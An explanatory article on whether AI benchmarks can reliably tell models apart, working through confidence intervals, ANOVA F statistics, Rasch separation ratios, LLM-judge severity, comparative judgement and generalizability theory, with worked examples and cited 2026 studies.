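# Can a benchmark tell models apart? Separation ratios, agreement coefficients and pairwise tests

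## What it means to tell models apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People use benchmarks to compare AI models, and they mostly read the results as a ranking. The ranking is useful only if the gaps between models are larger than the measurement error. Psychologists and educational researchers spent much of the twentieth century working out how to check this for exams and personality tests, and AI researchers have started to borrow their methods.

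*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on bookkeeping work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came second with 52.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came third with 51.5%. This gap of about one point is useful to someone choosing between the two for an accounts department only if it is larger than the gap two equally good models would show by luck. It should also turn up again if someone repeated the test, and it has to reflect skill at accounting rather than something else that the tasks or the grading happen to reward.

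### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a single question, prompt or task. APEX-Accounting has 160 items. Each one places the model in an invented company at the end of a month, gives it an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs, and asks it to do something like reconcile two ledgers. The model works through the files and returns a response.

A rater, either a person or a language model, then scores the response. Here it is a language model, called an LLM judge. Accountants wrote pass/fail criteria for each task, 13.7 on average. One criterion, for example, requires the answer to state that certain invoice lines total $23,500. The judge is given the task, one criterion and the model's final answer, and returns "met" or "not met". The response's score is the share of criteria met. Benchek and colleagues averaged each model's scores over three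 runs of each task, then over all tasks. A model's overall score, such as 52.6%, therefore summarizes about 6,500 verdicts.

The model would have met a different share of the criteria on other tasks, or in another run on the same tasks. The judge also makes mistakes. It disagreed with the majority of three experts on 49 of the 1,687 criteria they had labelled by hand, or about 3%. Noise is the part of a score that would change if somebody repeated the measurement with other items, raters or runs.

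Composite leaderboards combine several benchmarks into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations of very different sizes. A science test of 40 problems, with five attempts at each, carries 10% of the weight, and so does accuracy on a set of 3,000 factual questions, with one attempt at each. A model can thus gain one index point by solving four more science problems on every attempt, or by answering 300 more factual questions correctly. Both gains look the same on the leaderboard, but a model is much more likely to gain or lose four problems by luck than 300 questions.

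### Variance, standard errors and confidence intervals

To estimate the noise in a score, we need to define what the score is meant to measure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's items are a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible items. A model's true score is its average over the whole pool, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that average. Nobody actually samples accounting tasks this way, but without some such assumption there is no way to say how far off a score might be.

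Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Suppose a model scores 30, 50 and 70 on three tasks. The mean is 50, and the scores differ from it by −20, 0 and 20. The squares of these differences add up to 800, and dividing by one less than the number of tasks gives a variance of 400. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 20, and is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the scores.

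The standard error is the typical size of the noise in the average itself. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items:

standard error = standard deviation / √n

The standard error for the three tasks is 20/√3, or 11.5 points. With 300 tasks of the same variance it would be 1.2 points, so a hundred times as many tasks cuts the standard error to a tenth. When every item is scored only as right or wrong, Miller's formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers. A model that solves half of 160 such items has a standard error of 4 points. Partial credit in APEX-Accounting lowers this to about 1.9 points for the two models above.

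A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If we drew many new sets of items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. The published interval is 49.0 to 56.3 for Muse Spark and 47.6 to 55.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Benchek and colleagues computed these intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 160 tasks at random from the original 160, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the average, doing this 10,000 times to measure how much it varied.

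The two intervals overlap almost completely, but overlap is a crude test because it ignores that both models faced the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the noise. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference between the two models on each item and computing the standard error of those differences. On the tasks with complete runs for both models, Muse Spark leads by 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 5.1. The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish which model is better. They also do not show that the two are equal, since they are compatible with Muse Spark being five points better or nearly three points worse.

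That interval may be too narrow, because resampling single tasks ignores how the tasks are grouped. The 160 tasks come in ten groups of 16, and the tasks in a group share one company and many of its files, so a model that misreads the company may lose points on several tasks at once. Miller found that for one reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large.

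There is also no fixed number of points that is always enough to tell two models apart. On the 100 programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the interval for that gap runs from −1.4 to 9.7, which includes zero. Opus scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41. More items help, though perhaps less than one would hope. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reports that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) uses 4,861 items to test whether systems can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. Its top systems differ by a point or less, so it reports them as equals rather than ranking them in strict order.

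Small gaps matter because claims of progress rest on them. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 software tasks. Its top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. But the top score on a noisy benchmark probably reflects some good luck as well as ability. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and re-ranked all 173 models, and estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the top score. Seven of the 13 records beat the previous one by less than that. Some of those seven may well have been real improvements, but the scores alone can't show which.

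### Discrimination, reliability and validity

So far the question has been whether scores differ by more than noise, which is called discrimination. The answer can be different for a pair of models than for a whole leaderboard. On APEX-Accounting, the top model, Claude Fable 5, beat the last, Qwen3.5, by 32 points, which is more than noise could plausibly explain. The benchmark therefore separates some of its nine models, even though the order of second and third place remains uncertain. Statistics such as the F statistic and the separation ratio describe the whole leaderboard by comparing the spread of the models' average scores with the noise in those averages.

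Reliability is the degree to which a second measurement would put the models in the same order. It is expressed as the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between the models, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Stanford's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, works through a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90 on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error is then 5 × √(1 − 0.90), or 1.58 points, and the interval around any one model's score is about 3.2 points either way. A gap between two models contains the noise of both, so if their errors are independent, it has to reach roughly 4.4 points to meet the same standard. Even with a reliability as high as 0.90, a one-point gap is too small to tell two models apart.

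How stable a ranking looks also depends on which part of the evaluation is repeated. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had the same LLM judge grade the same answers from ten models ten times, with its settings fixed to minimise randomness. On one benchmark, the judge's verdicts flipped at a rate of 4.9%. These flips mostly averaged out. The same models made up the top three and the top five every time, though some neighbours in the middle swapped places. But when Ayyagari also allowed for the choice of prompts, between four and six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models became statistically indistinguishable. A leaderboard can therefore stay nearly the same each time it is re-run, even if much of its fine ordering depends on which prompts its makers chose.

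Repeating a measurement does not correct a consistent error. Stanford gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but inaccurate. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) describes validity as whether an evaluation captures the construct it claims to. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Testing specialists now find that wording too loose. Guilford Press' *Reliability and Validity* (2018) points out that it is often impossible to define such a trait precisely enough to check, and that a test also has to suit its use. For example, a test that judged extroversion by the loudness of a person's voice would be a poor way to pick telemarketers. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* therefore ties validity to particular interpretations and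 uses of scores. In this sense, validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named ability.

Benchek and colleagues acknowledge such a gap in APEX-Accounting. Its tasks cover month-end bookkeeping but not tax or audit. Its makers also removed 24 candidate tasks on which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information, which accountants do constantly. A score may therefore be a fair guide to how well a model closes the books but a poor guide to its accounting ability in general. Confidence intervals can't reveal this gap, because every re-run omits the same kinds of work.

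"Discriminant validity" refers to distinguishing between the things that tests measure, rather than between models. The term goes back to the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who in 1959 proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies the idea to AI evaluations, which have convergent validity if they correlate with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they can distinguish constructs that ought to be distinct. By contrast, the "discriminability score" that Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute for 15 benchmarks in *Benchmark²* is about how far apart the models' scores lie. If a test of reasoning and a test of factual knowledge both spread ten models from 20% to 90%, in the same order and at almost the same scores, each discriminates between the models very well, but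 together they have poor discriminant validity because nothing in the results suggests that they measure two different things.

### Five models and four raters

A small invented example lets us work the statistics by hand. Four raters each score five models on the same items, using a 10-point scale. Each entry is one rater's average score for one model across all items.

| Model | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean |
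|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| B | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| C | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| D | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| E | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A leaderboard would print only the last column, with A in first place, but the other columns show that the raters disagree about the order. Raters 2 and 4 prefer B to A, and C is second for Rater 1 but fourth for Rater 3. Rater 1 also scores the models one point higher than Rater 3 on average, which equals the gap between A and D in the final means. Because each entry is an average over items, the table doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different set of items.

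Which of these five models can one tell apart?

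## Analysis of variance and the separation ratio

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, is the usual first step in comparing more than two averages. It divides the variation in a table of scores by source. In the five-model table, some of the variation comes from the models, some from how strict the raters are, and the rest is left over. If the gaps between the models' averages are much larger than the leftover variation could produce, at least some of the models really differ.

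### Dividing up the variation

The average of all 20 scores is 6.4. The averages for models A to E differ from it by 1.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −3.0 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 11.84. Each model's average is based on four scores, so the sum of squares for models is 4 × 11.84, or 47.36.

The raters' averages are 6.9, 6.4, 5.9 and 6.4, so Rater 1 is half a point more generous than the overall average of 6.4 and Rater 3 is half a point stricter. The squares of these differences add up to 0.5. Each rater scored five models, so the sum of squares for raters is 5 × 0.5 = 2.50.

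The residual is the part of each score that neither the model nor the rater accounts for. Model A averages 7.6 and Rater 1 scores half a point above average, so Rater 1's expected score for A is 8.1. The actual score is 8.7, so the residual is 0.6. The squares of all 20 residuals add up to 3.68.

One can't compare these sums directly, because a sum with more terms tends to be larger. ANOVA therefore divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently, to get a mean square. The five models' differences from the overall average must add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth, and the models have four degrees of freedom. The raters have three, and the residuals have 4 × 3 = 12.

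| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 47.36 | 4 | 11.84 |
| Raters | 2.50 | 3 | 0.833 |
| Residual | 3.68 | 12 | 0.307 |

The F statistic for models is their mean square divided by the residual mean square:

F = 11.84 / 0.307 = 38.6

### What F tests

If all five models were equally good, their averages would still differ a little, because each comes from four noisy ratings. The variance of an average of four ratings is a quarter of the noise variance of a single rating, and the sum of squares for models multiplies it by four. The mean square for models would therefore be close to the noise variance of a single rating, 0.307, and F would be close to 1. With 4 and 12 degrees of freedom, F would exceed 3.26 by chance only 5% of the time, and 38.6 about once in a million.

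So the five models are not all equal. F doesn't show which ones differ, and in this table almost all of it comes from one model, E. E's difference from the overall average supplies 9.00 of the 11.84. If A, B, C and D had all averaged exactly 7.15, with the same residuals, F would still have been 36.7. "F = 38.6" alone therefore doesn't show whether the benchmark can rank all five models or only separate one weak model from the rest. That requires testing each pair of models.

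F also grows with the amount of data. Forty raters who disagreed to the same extent as these four would give an F of about 377, although the models would be no further apart, so F is a poor way to compare benchmarks of different sizes. This F also doesn't include any noise from the choice of items.

### The separation ratio

The separation ratio makes the same comparison easier to read. It comes from Rasch measurement, a family of models named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the simplest of these models, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Fitting the model to test results gives an ability estimate for each person, with a standard error. The ratio is used to judge whether the test has spread people out by more than those errors.

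The calculation in Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics* starts from the fact that noise makes measured scores more spread out than true scores. If the noise has nothing to do with the true scores, the variances add up, and so

true variance = observed variance − error variance

In the five-model table, the observed variance of the models' averages is 11.84/4, or 2.96. The error variance of one average is the residual mean square divided by the number of raters, 0.307/4, or 0.077. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance leaves a true variance of about 2.88, which gives a true standard deviation of 1.70 points. The square root of the error variance, 0.277 points, is the root mean square error. It has that name because standard errors in a Rasch analysis differ from person to person, so one squares them, averages them and takes the root.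 Here every model has the same four raters and so the same error.

The separation ratio, G, is the true standard deviation divided by the root mean square error:

G = 1.70 / 0.277 = 6.13

The real differences between these models are therefore about six times the typical error. The raters' strictness doesn't affect this ratio, because every rater scored every model, so a generous rater raises all five averages equally.

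Reliability is the share of the observed variance that is true variance, here 2.88/2.96, or 0.974. The observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance, so dividing the numerator and denominator by the error variance shows that reliability equals G²/(1 + G²).

F contains the same information. It equals the observed variance of the averages divided by their error variance, since the number of raters appears in both and cancels out. That makes F equal to 1 + G², and two short formulas follow:

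G = √(F − 1)

reliability = 1 − 1/F

With F = 38.6, they again give 6.13 and 0.974. When F is below 1, the estimated true variance is negative. A variance can't be negative, so analysts normally report a separation of zero.

G is useful alongside reliability because reliability values bunch up near 1. A small rise in reliability from 0.94 to 0.97 takes G from 4 to about 6, which means that the noise has shrunk by a third relative to the differences between models. Both numbers depend on the models tested as well as the benchmark. Rasch Measurement Transactions criticizes the common practice of reporting reliabilities as fixed properties of a test, when they depend just as much on who took it.

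The term "Separation Index" is used inconsistently. According to Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Number of Person or Item Strata*, the RUMM2020 documentation uses it for the reliability, while other authors use it for G. Confusing the two can seriously mislead readers, because a reliability of 0.9 is good, but a G of 0.9 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.45.

Other measures have similar names. Dividing the standard deviation of the models' averages by the typical standard deviation of the ratings within a model, for instance, gives 2.7 for the same five models. This ratio describes single ratings, so it does not account for the reduction in noise from averaging four of them. *Language Model Council* (2024), in which language models judge one another's answers, reports "separability", the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Comparing two published figures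 therefore requires checking the formula behind each.

### Counting distinct levels

Rasch analysts also convert G into a number of levels, or strata, that a test can tell apart. If true scores follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so the analysts start with a range four true standard deviations wide. They add one standard error to it because noise spreads the measured scores a little further.

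Next comes the distance between levels. Since a gap between two scores contains the noise of both, it is significant at the 5% level only if it reaches 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 standard errors, which Rasch Measurement Transactions rounds up to 3. The number of levels is the range divided by this distance:

levels = (4 × true SD + 1 × error) / (3 × error) = (4G + 1)/3

| F | G | Reliability | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
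| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 | 4.3 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.94 | 5.7 |
| 37 | 6 | 0.97 | 8.3 |

Linacre's *Reliability - separation - strata*, a help page for the Rasch program Facets, says that a test with a G of 2 can distinguish very high, middle and very low performers. At a G of 1, half the observed variance is noise, and the test distinguishes either one level or two, depending on rounding.

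For the five models, the formula gives (4 × 6.13 + 1)/3, or 8.5 levels, which is impossible because five models can't occupy more than five levels. In points, the formula divides a range of 7.1 into steps of 0.83, but the models are not normally distributed over that range. Four of them lie within one point of each other, and the fifth, E, is 3.2 points below them and accounts for most of the large standard deviation. At most three models, A, D and E, are all at least 0.83 points apart.

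Five models spaced evenly, 1.09 points apart, would have the same variance as those in the table and, with the same residuals, the same F, G and 8.5 levels. All five really would be distinct, each almost four standard errors from the next. The formula gives the same result for both benchmarks because it uses only the standard deviation and assumes the shape of the distribution.

A user whose analysis had three scoring criteria asked Linacre about the 32 strata that Facets had reported. Linacre explained that the number describes a hypothetical, normally distributed population of criteria with the same spread and precision as the real three. Each of the three had so many observations that its standard error was tiny, so many levels would fit into that population. The count is therefore informative for a few hundred exam candidates, but it adds little to G for the five or ten models on a typical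 leaderboard.

A more cautious version uses G itself as the number of levels. Linacre recommends it when the extreme scores are probably accidents or when in doubt, and keeps (4G + 1)/3 for when they reflect extreme ability. Benjamin Wright, one of the formula's two developers, preferred G when he taught. In the five-model table, G still gives six levels, one more than there are models.

### Why raters should not separate

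One can also compute F and G for the raters. According to Linacre, the people a test measures should be "reliably different" but its raters "reliably the same". A low value is therefore better for raters, because a high separation between them means that some are consistently stricter than others.

For the four raters in the table, F is 0.833/0.307, or 2.7, and G is 1.3. That F is below 3.49, the value it would exceed 5% of the time by chance alone, so the raters may be equally strict. With only five models per rater, though, the test could easily miss a real difference.

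Differences in strictness don't harm the ranking if every rater scores every model, but they distort it when each rater scores only some of the models. If only Rater 3 had scored model B and only Rater 1 had scored model D, both models would have received 6.7, although B leads D by 0.8 points when all four raters score both.

LLM judges differ considerably in strictness. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, then had each model score all the answers from 1 to 10. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a two-way ANOVA, the judge's identity had a highly significant effect on the scores. Averaged over the five models' answers, Gemini gave a score of 9.0 and GPT gave 7.6.

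Applying the arithmetic of the five-model table to the 25 averages in their results gives a mean square of 2.50 for models, 2.02 for judges and 0.33 for the residual. F is therefore 7.7 for the models and 6.2 for the judges. G is 2.6 for the models and 2.3 for the judges, so the evaluation separates the judges almost as clearly as it separates the models.

Judges differ in more than strictness. Qwen tied for first place when it judged itself, but all four other judges put it last. Qwen's preference for itself is specific to one pairing of judge and model, so the ANOVA counts it as residual, although it would probably recur in every repetition. The judges also disagreed about how far apart the models were. The scores Qwen gave the five models ranged only from 7.87 to 8.02, while those Claude gave ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. Adding or subtracting a constant for each judge can't correct this difference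 in spread.

Rasch analysts handle strictness by including each rater's severity in the model, which lets them estimate it and remove it from the scores. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a many-facet Rasch model to study language models that rate social media comments for hate speech. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one answer category over the category below it equal the comment's hatefulness, minus the difficulty of the survey question, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that category. Across 33 language models, severity correlated at 0.52 with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so more capable models tended to require more before they called a comment hateful. Replacing an old judge with a newer one may therefore shift every benchmark score even if the tested models stay the same.

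### F as a score for judges

Raters should differ little in strictness, but each of them should be good at telling the models apart. EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* uses F to measure this in LLM judges. In its version with 19 writing models, a judge read 19 pieces of creative writing from each and scored every piece on 36 criteria. The judge's own score was the average of four numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

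- the average Pearson correlation of the judge's scores with outside rankings of the 19 models
- the average Kendall correlation with the same rankings, which uses only the order
- the ANOVA F statistic
- the standard deviation of the 19 models' scores

The outside rankings were EQ-Bench's own scores and the ratings from LMSys Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers.

Using F this way makes sense because all judges read the same texts. *Language Model Council* notes that the separation between scores depends on the judge, the test and how different the participants are, and that any of these can reduce it to zero. When the texts are fixed, a low F is due to the judge or to chance.

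The standard deviation, which determines a quarter of the final score, is harder to justify. If a judge doubled every score's distance from the average, its standard deviation and its noise would both double, and F would stay the same. EQ-Bench describes the standard deviation as a rough proxy for discriminative power, but a judge can also raise it by using more of the scale.

F can be high even when a judge isn't measuring quality. A judge that gave longer texts higher scores would be very consistent, and its F would be high if some models habitually wrote more than others. The two correlations offer some protection, because such a judge would probably match the outside rankings less well, but this depends on how good those rankings are. According to EQ-Bench, 19 pieces per model is also a small number, so results vary between runs and the intervals around each model's score are wide.

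### The assumptions behind F

The 36 criteria make Judgemark look larger than it is. A judge that gives a story a low score on one criterion tends to give it low scores on many others, so 36 scores for one story contain far less information than one score for each of 36 stories. ANOVA assumes that the residuals are independent, and F is usually too high when they are not.

Copying each rater's column once in the five-model table produces this effect. There now seem to be eight raters, and F rises from 38.6 to 90.1 and G from 6.1 to 9.4, although the copies add no information. Linacre compares this to running multiple-choice answer sheets through the scanner twice and claiming a more reliable test. He warns that Facets overestimates reliability when raters behave like "scoring machines" rather than independent experts.

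Asking the same LLM judge to grade the same answer several times, as Ayyagari did, comes close to this. The repetitions show how often the judge's verdict changes, but treating ten verdicts on one answer as ten raters ignores both the judge's persistent tendencies and how much the model's answer would have changed on another run.

ANOVA also assumes that the noise is equally large for all models, because it pools the residuals into a single mean square. The five-model table violates this assumption, since all four residuals for E are zero and the whole 3.68 comes from A, B, C and D. Including E in the average makes the noise look smaller than it is among the top four, which are the models that are hard to tell apart.

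Unequal noise is common on scales with a maximum. When Gemini was the judge in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, its scores for its own answers averaged 9.88 out of 10, with a confidence interval of ±0.06. Its scores for Qwen's answers averaged 7.16, with an interval of ±0.27, so the variance for Qwen was about 20 times as large. A score can be at most 0.12 above an average of 9.88, so Gemini's scores bunch up near the maximum.

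The maximum score also compresses real differences. Three of the five models had averages between 9.62 and 9.88 from this judge, so a much better model could have scored only 0.12 points above the highest of them. Since the noise shrinks along with the differences, F can come out too high or too low.

Percentages of correct answers have the same problem at both ends of the scale. Rasch models reduce it by working in log-odds, which stretch the ends, so going from 95% to 98% counts for more than twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. Whether a gain near the top deserves that much weight depends on whether the last few items are harder or just badly written.

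Finally, averaging ratings treats every step on the scale as equal. In the hate speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol, the steps were out of order for some questions. A comment should have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree", but on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds of the nine main LLM raters had no consistent order. The raters agreed with one another quite well on the violence question, so measuring their agreement would not have revealed the fault.

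### Separation from pairwise comparisons

Instead of scoring responses on a scale, raters can look at two and choose the better one. Educational researchers call this comparative judgement and use it for essays and other work that is hard to mark with a checklist. AI leaderboards based on votes between two answers work in much the same way.

To turn the votes into scores, analysts usually fit the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response, or each AI model, a score θ such that

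probability that i beats j = exp(θᵢ − θⱼ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If two competitors have equal scores, each wins half the time. A competitor that leads by one unit wins 73% of comparisons. Mathematically, this is the Rasch model with a second competitor in place of the question. Each score has a standard error, so one can subtract the error variance from the observed variance as before and compute G and the reliability, which is called scale separation reliability in this setting.

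Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, doubted that separation reliability meant the same thing for comparisons as for tests, and checked it on 27 datasets, mostly from education. They split each group of assessors in half, in up to 1,000 different ways, and computed separate scores from each half. If separation reliability works as intended, its value in one half should be close to the correlation between the two halves' scores. They found that the two numbers should rarely differ by more than 0.3, which they considered a small difference. That is a loose fit, because a reliability of 0.8 could go with a correlation of 0.5. The two halves were also not fully independent, because the software had chosen each pair based on all earlier pairs.

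*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 101 datasets. It accepts separation reliability as a stand-in for agreement between groups of raters, but recommends a minimum of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. This raises the minimum G from about 1.5 to 2.

They also found that ten comparisons per response are generally enough. A simulation study, *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), recommends 41. Its aim was stricter, to find how many comparisons make the estimated variance and the confidence intervals accurate. The figure depends partly on the number of responses and how much they differ. The larger number seems safer for a leaderboard, because readers use the intervals as well as the overall order. The same study lists conditions under which separation reliability may be too high, including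 disagreement among raters about what counts as good and possibly a small true variance. Both are likely when people vote on answers from a few models of similar quality.

The most serious distortion comes from how the pairs are chosen. Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one usually yields little information, so adaptive schemes use earlier results to pair responses of similar quality. Advocates of these schemes have reported very high reliability from few comparisons. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the statistic substantially, with values above 0.8 even for random data, where the correct value was zero.

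If 20 essays are equally good, some will still win more often than others by luck in the first few rounds. An adaptive scheme then begins to match lucky winners with each other and losers with each other. Some of the winners win again and move further up. The scheme now rarely compares essays at the top with essays at the bottom, although those comparisons would show that the essays are equal. The scores can therefore spread apart, and the formula counts this spread as true variance.

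A leaderboard that uses current ratings to choose the next pair of models runs the same risk. Random pairing avoids it but requires more comparisons. Another option is to keep the adaptive pairing, have two separate groups of raters each produce a ranking from scratch, and report the correlation between the two rankings.

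## Sources of noise and how to divide the variance among them

The separation ratio divides the real differences between models by noise, so its value depends on which sources of noise it includes. In the five-model table, only the models and raters vary. The G of 6.1 is therefore evidence that four similar raters would give these models nearly the same averages on the same items, but it does not show whether this would hold for other items.

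### What has to be repeated

To measure a source of noise, one has to change that source and hold the rest of the evaluation fixed.

| Source | What to repeat | Claim it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of items | Test the same models on more items of the same kind | A is better than B at this kind of task, and not only on these items |
| Randomness in a model's responses | Run the model again on the same items | A would beat B in another run |
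| Raters' severity | Have several raters score the same responses | A's score is 70, whoever rates it |
| Raters' inconsistency with one another | Have several raters score several models | Other raters would also put A above B |
| Randomness in one LLM judge | Have the judge score the same response again | This judge prefers A's response |
| Prompt wording | Reword the instructions to the model or the judge | The result doesn't depend on one phrasing |

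A benchmark's items serve as repetitions of one another, so the variation among them shows how much the average might change with another sample of items, and no second benchmark is needed. Measuring the noise from other sources requires new data. For example, a benchmark with one response per item, one judge and one prompt can't show how much its results would change with a different judge or prompt.

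### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends analysis of variance to several sources of noise at once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes it as a way to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that the researcher would find equally acceptable.

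Suppose every model answers every item and every rater scores every response. Each score is then a sum of eight terms:

score = overall mean + model + item + rater + model-by-item + model-by-rater + item-by-rater + residual

The variance of each term after the overall mean is a variance component. The model component is the signal because it measures real differences between models. The item component is large if some items are harder than others for all models, and the rater component is large if some raters are stricter than others.

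The next three terms are interactions. A model that has memorized the answer to one question does better on it than its ability and the question's difficulty would predict, which adds to the model-by-item component. A rater who likes one model's style on every item adds to the model-by-rater component, as Qwen did by favouring its own answers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A rater who misunderstands one question and marks every model down on it adds to the item-by-rater component. Whatever remains goes into the residual.

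We can estimate the variance components from the mean squares of an ANOVA. In the five-model table, the mean square for models should equal the residual variance plus four times the model component, since each model has four ratings. The model component is therefore (11.84 − 0.307)/4, or 2.88, which is the true variance calculated earlier. The rater component is (0.833 − 0.307)/5, or 0.11.

Some variance components cannot be separated unless the design includes repetitions. If each rater scores each model's answer to each item only once, the residual combines a rater's lasting objection to a particular answer with variation in the score that rater would give on another day. Similarly, if each model answers each item once and all the raters score that one response, a lucky answer raises all their scores and is counted as model-by-item variance, as if the model were especially good at that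 item.

The researcher also has to decide which conditions could have been different. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) points out that the usual correlation between two raters treats the essay topic as fixed. A high correlation shows that another rater would agree about essays on this topic, but most users want to know how well the students write in general. It is less clear whether LLM judges should count as fixed. A team that will always use the same judge can treat it as part of the benchmark's definition, but a team that claims one model writes better than another needs the result to hold for other reasonable judges too.

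### Relative and absolute error

If every model faces the same items and raters, item difficulty and rater severity cancel when we compare models, as the raters' strictness did in the five-model table. Only noise that affects models differently can change the ranking. This is relative error:

relative error variance = (model-by-item)/items + (model-by-rater)/raters + residual/(items × raters)

Averaging divides each variance component by its number of independent draws. With 100 items and two raters, a model's score averages over 100 model-by-item effects but only two model-by-rater effects.

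Absolute error also includes the three components that cancel in a ranking:

absolute error variance = relative error variance + item/items + rater/raters + (item-by-rater)/(items × raters)

Absolute error matters when a decision depends on the score itself, for example if a company will only use a model that scores at least 80%. It also matters when someone compares a new model's score with older scores from a different judge, because any difference in the judges' severity no longer cancels out.

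The reliability of the ranking is the model component divided by the sum of the model component and the relative error variance. This equals 1 − 1/F in the five-model table. Using the absolute error variance instead gives a lower number. Texts name these ratios differently, so a published coefficient is hard to interpret without its formula. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses "generalizability coefficient" for the relative ratio. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses it for the absolute ratio, which it also calls the index of dependability. Stanford's chapter on reliability uses it for the relative ratio and also for the model's share of all the variance in a single response, where item difficulty counts against reliability.

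### Choosing the number of items and raters

Once a pilot study has estimated the components, the same formulas predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the components, in squared points, are 4 for models, 60 for model-by-item, 1 for model-by-rater and 35 for the residual. With 100 items and two raters,

relative error variance = 60/100 + 1/2 + 35/200 = 1.275

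reliability = 4/(4 + 1.275) = 0.76

Doubling the items to 200 raises the reliability to 0.82, and doubling the raters to four raises it to 0.81. Both changes double the number of ratings, but more items also require more responses from every model. Four raters may therefore be the better choice if the raters are cheap LLM judges and the tasks take the models hours to complete.

| Items | 1 rater | 2 raters | 4 raters | Unlimited raters |
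|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With two raters, the reliability cannot exceed 0.89, however many items are added. More items shrink the first and last terms of the error towards zero, but the middle term, which comes from model-by-rater variance, stays at 1/2, so the reliability approaches 4/4.5. The middle term doesn't shrink because a rater who prefers one model's style brings that preference to every new item. Model-by-rater variance therefore sets the limit, even though it is only 1% of the total here.

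A benchmark can rank models reliably without measuring their score levels reliably. Suppose the variance components also included 150 for items, 6 for raters and 20 for item-by-rater. The design with 100 items and two raters would then have an absolute error variance of 5.875, and the absolute ratio would be 0.41, against 0.76 for the ranking. About two thirds of the extra error comes from differences in rater severity, which two raters are too few to average out.

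### How much one judge limits real benchmarks

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this limit for LLM judges. The study tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 systems. The systems responded to items sampled from three benchmarks, and nine judges each scored the responses three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand then calculated the highest reliability possible with a single judge and unlimited items.

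| Benchmark | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
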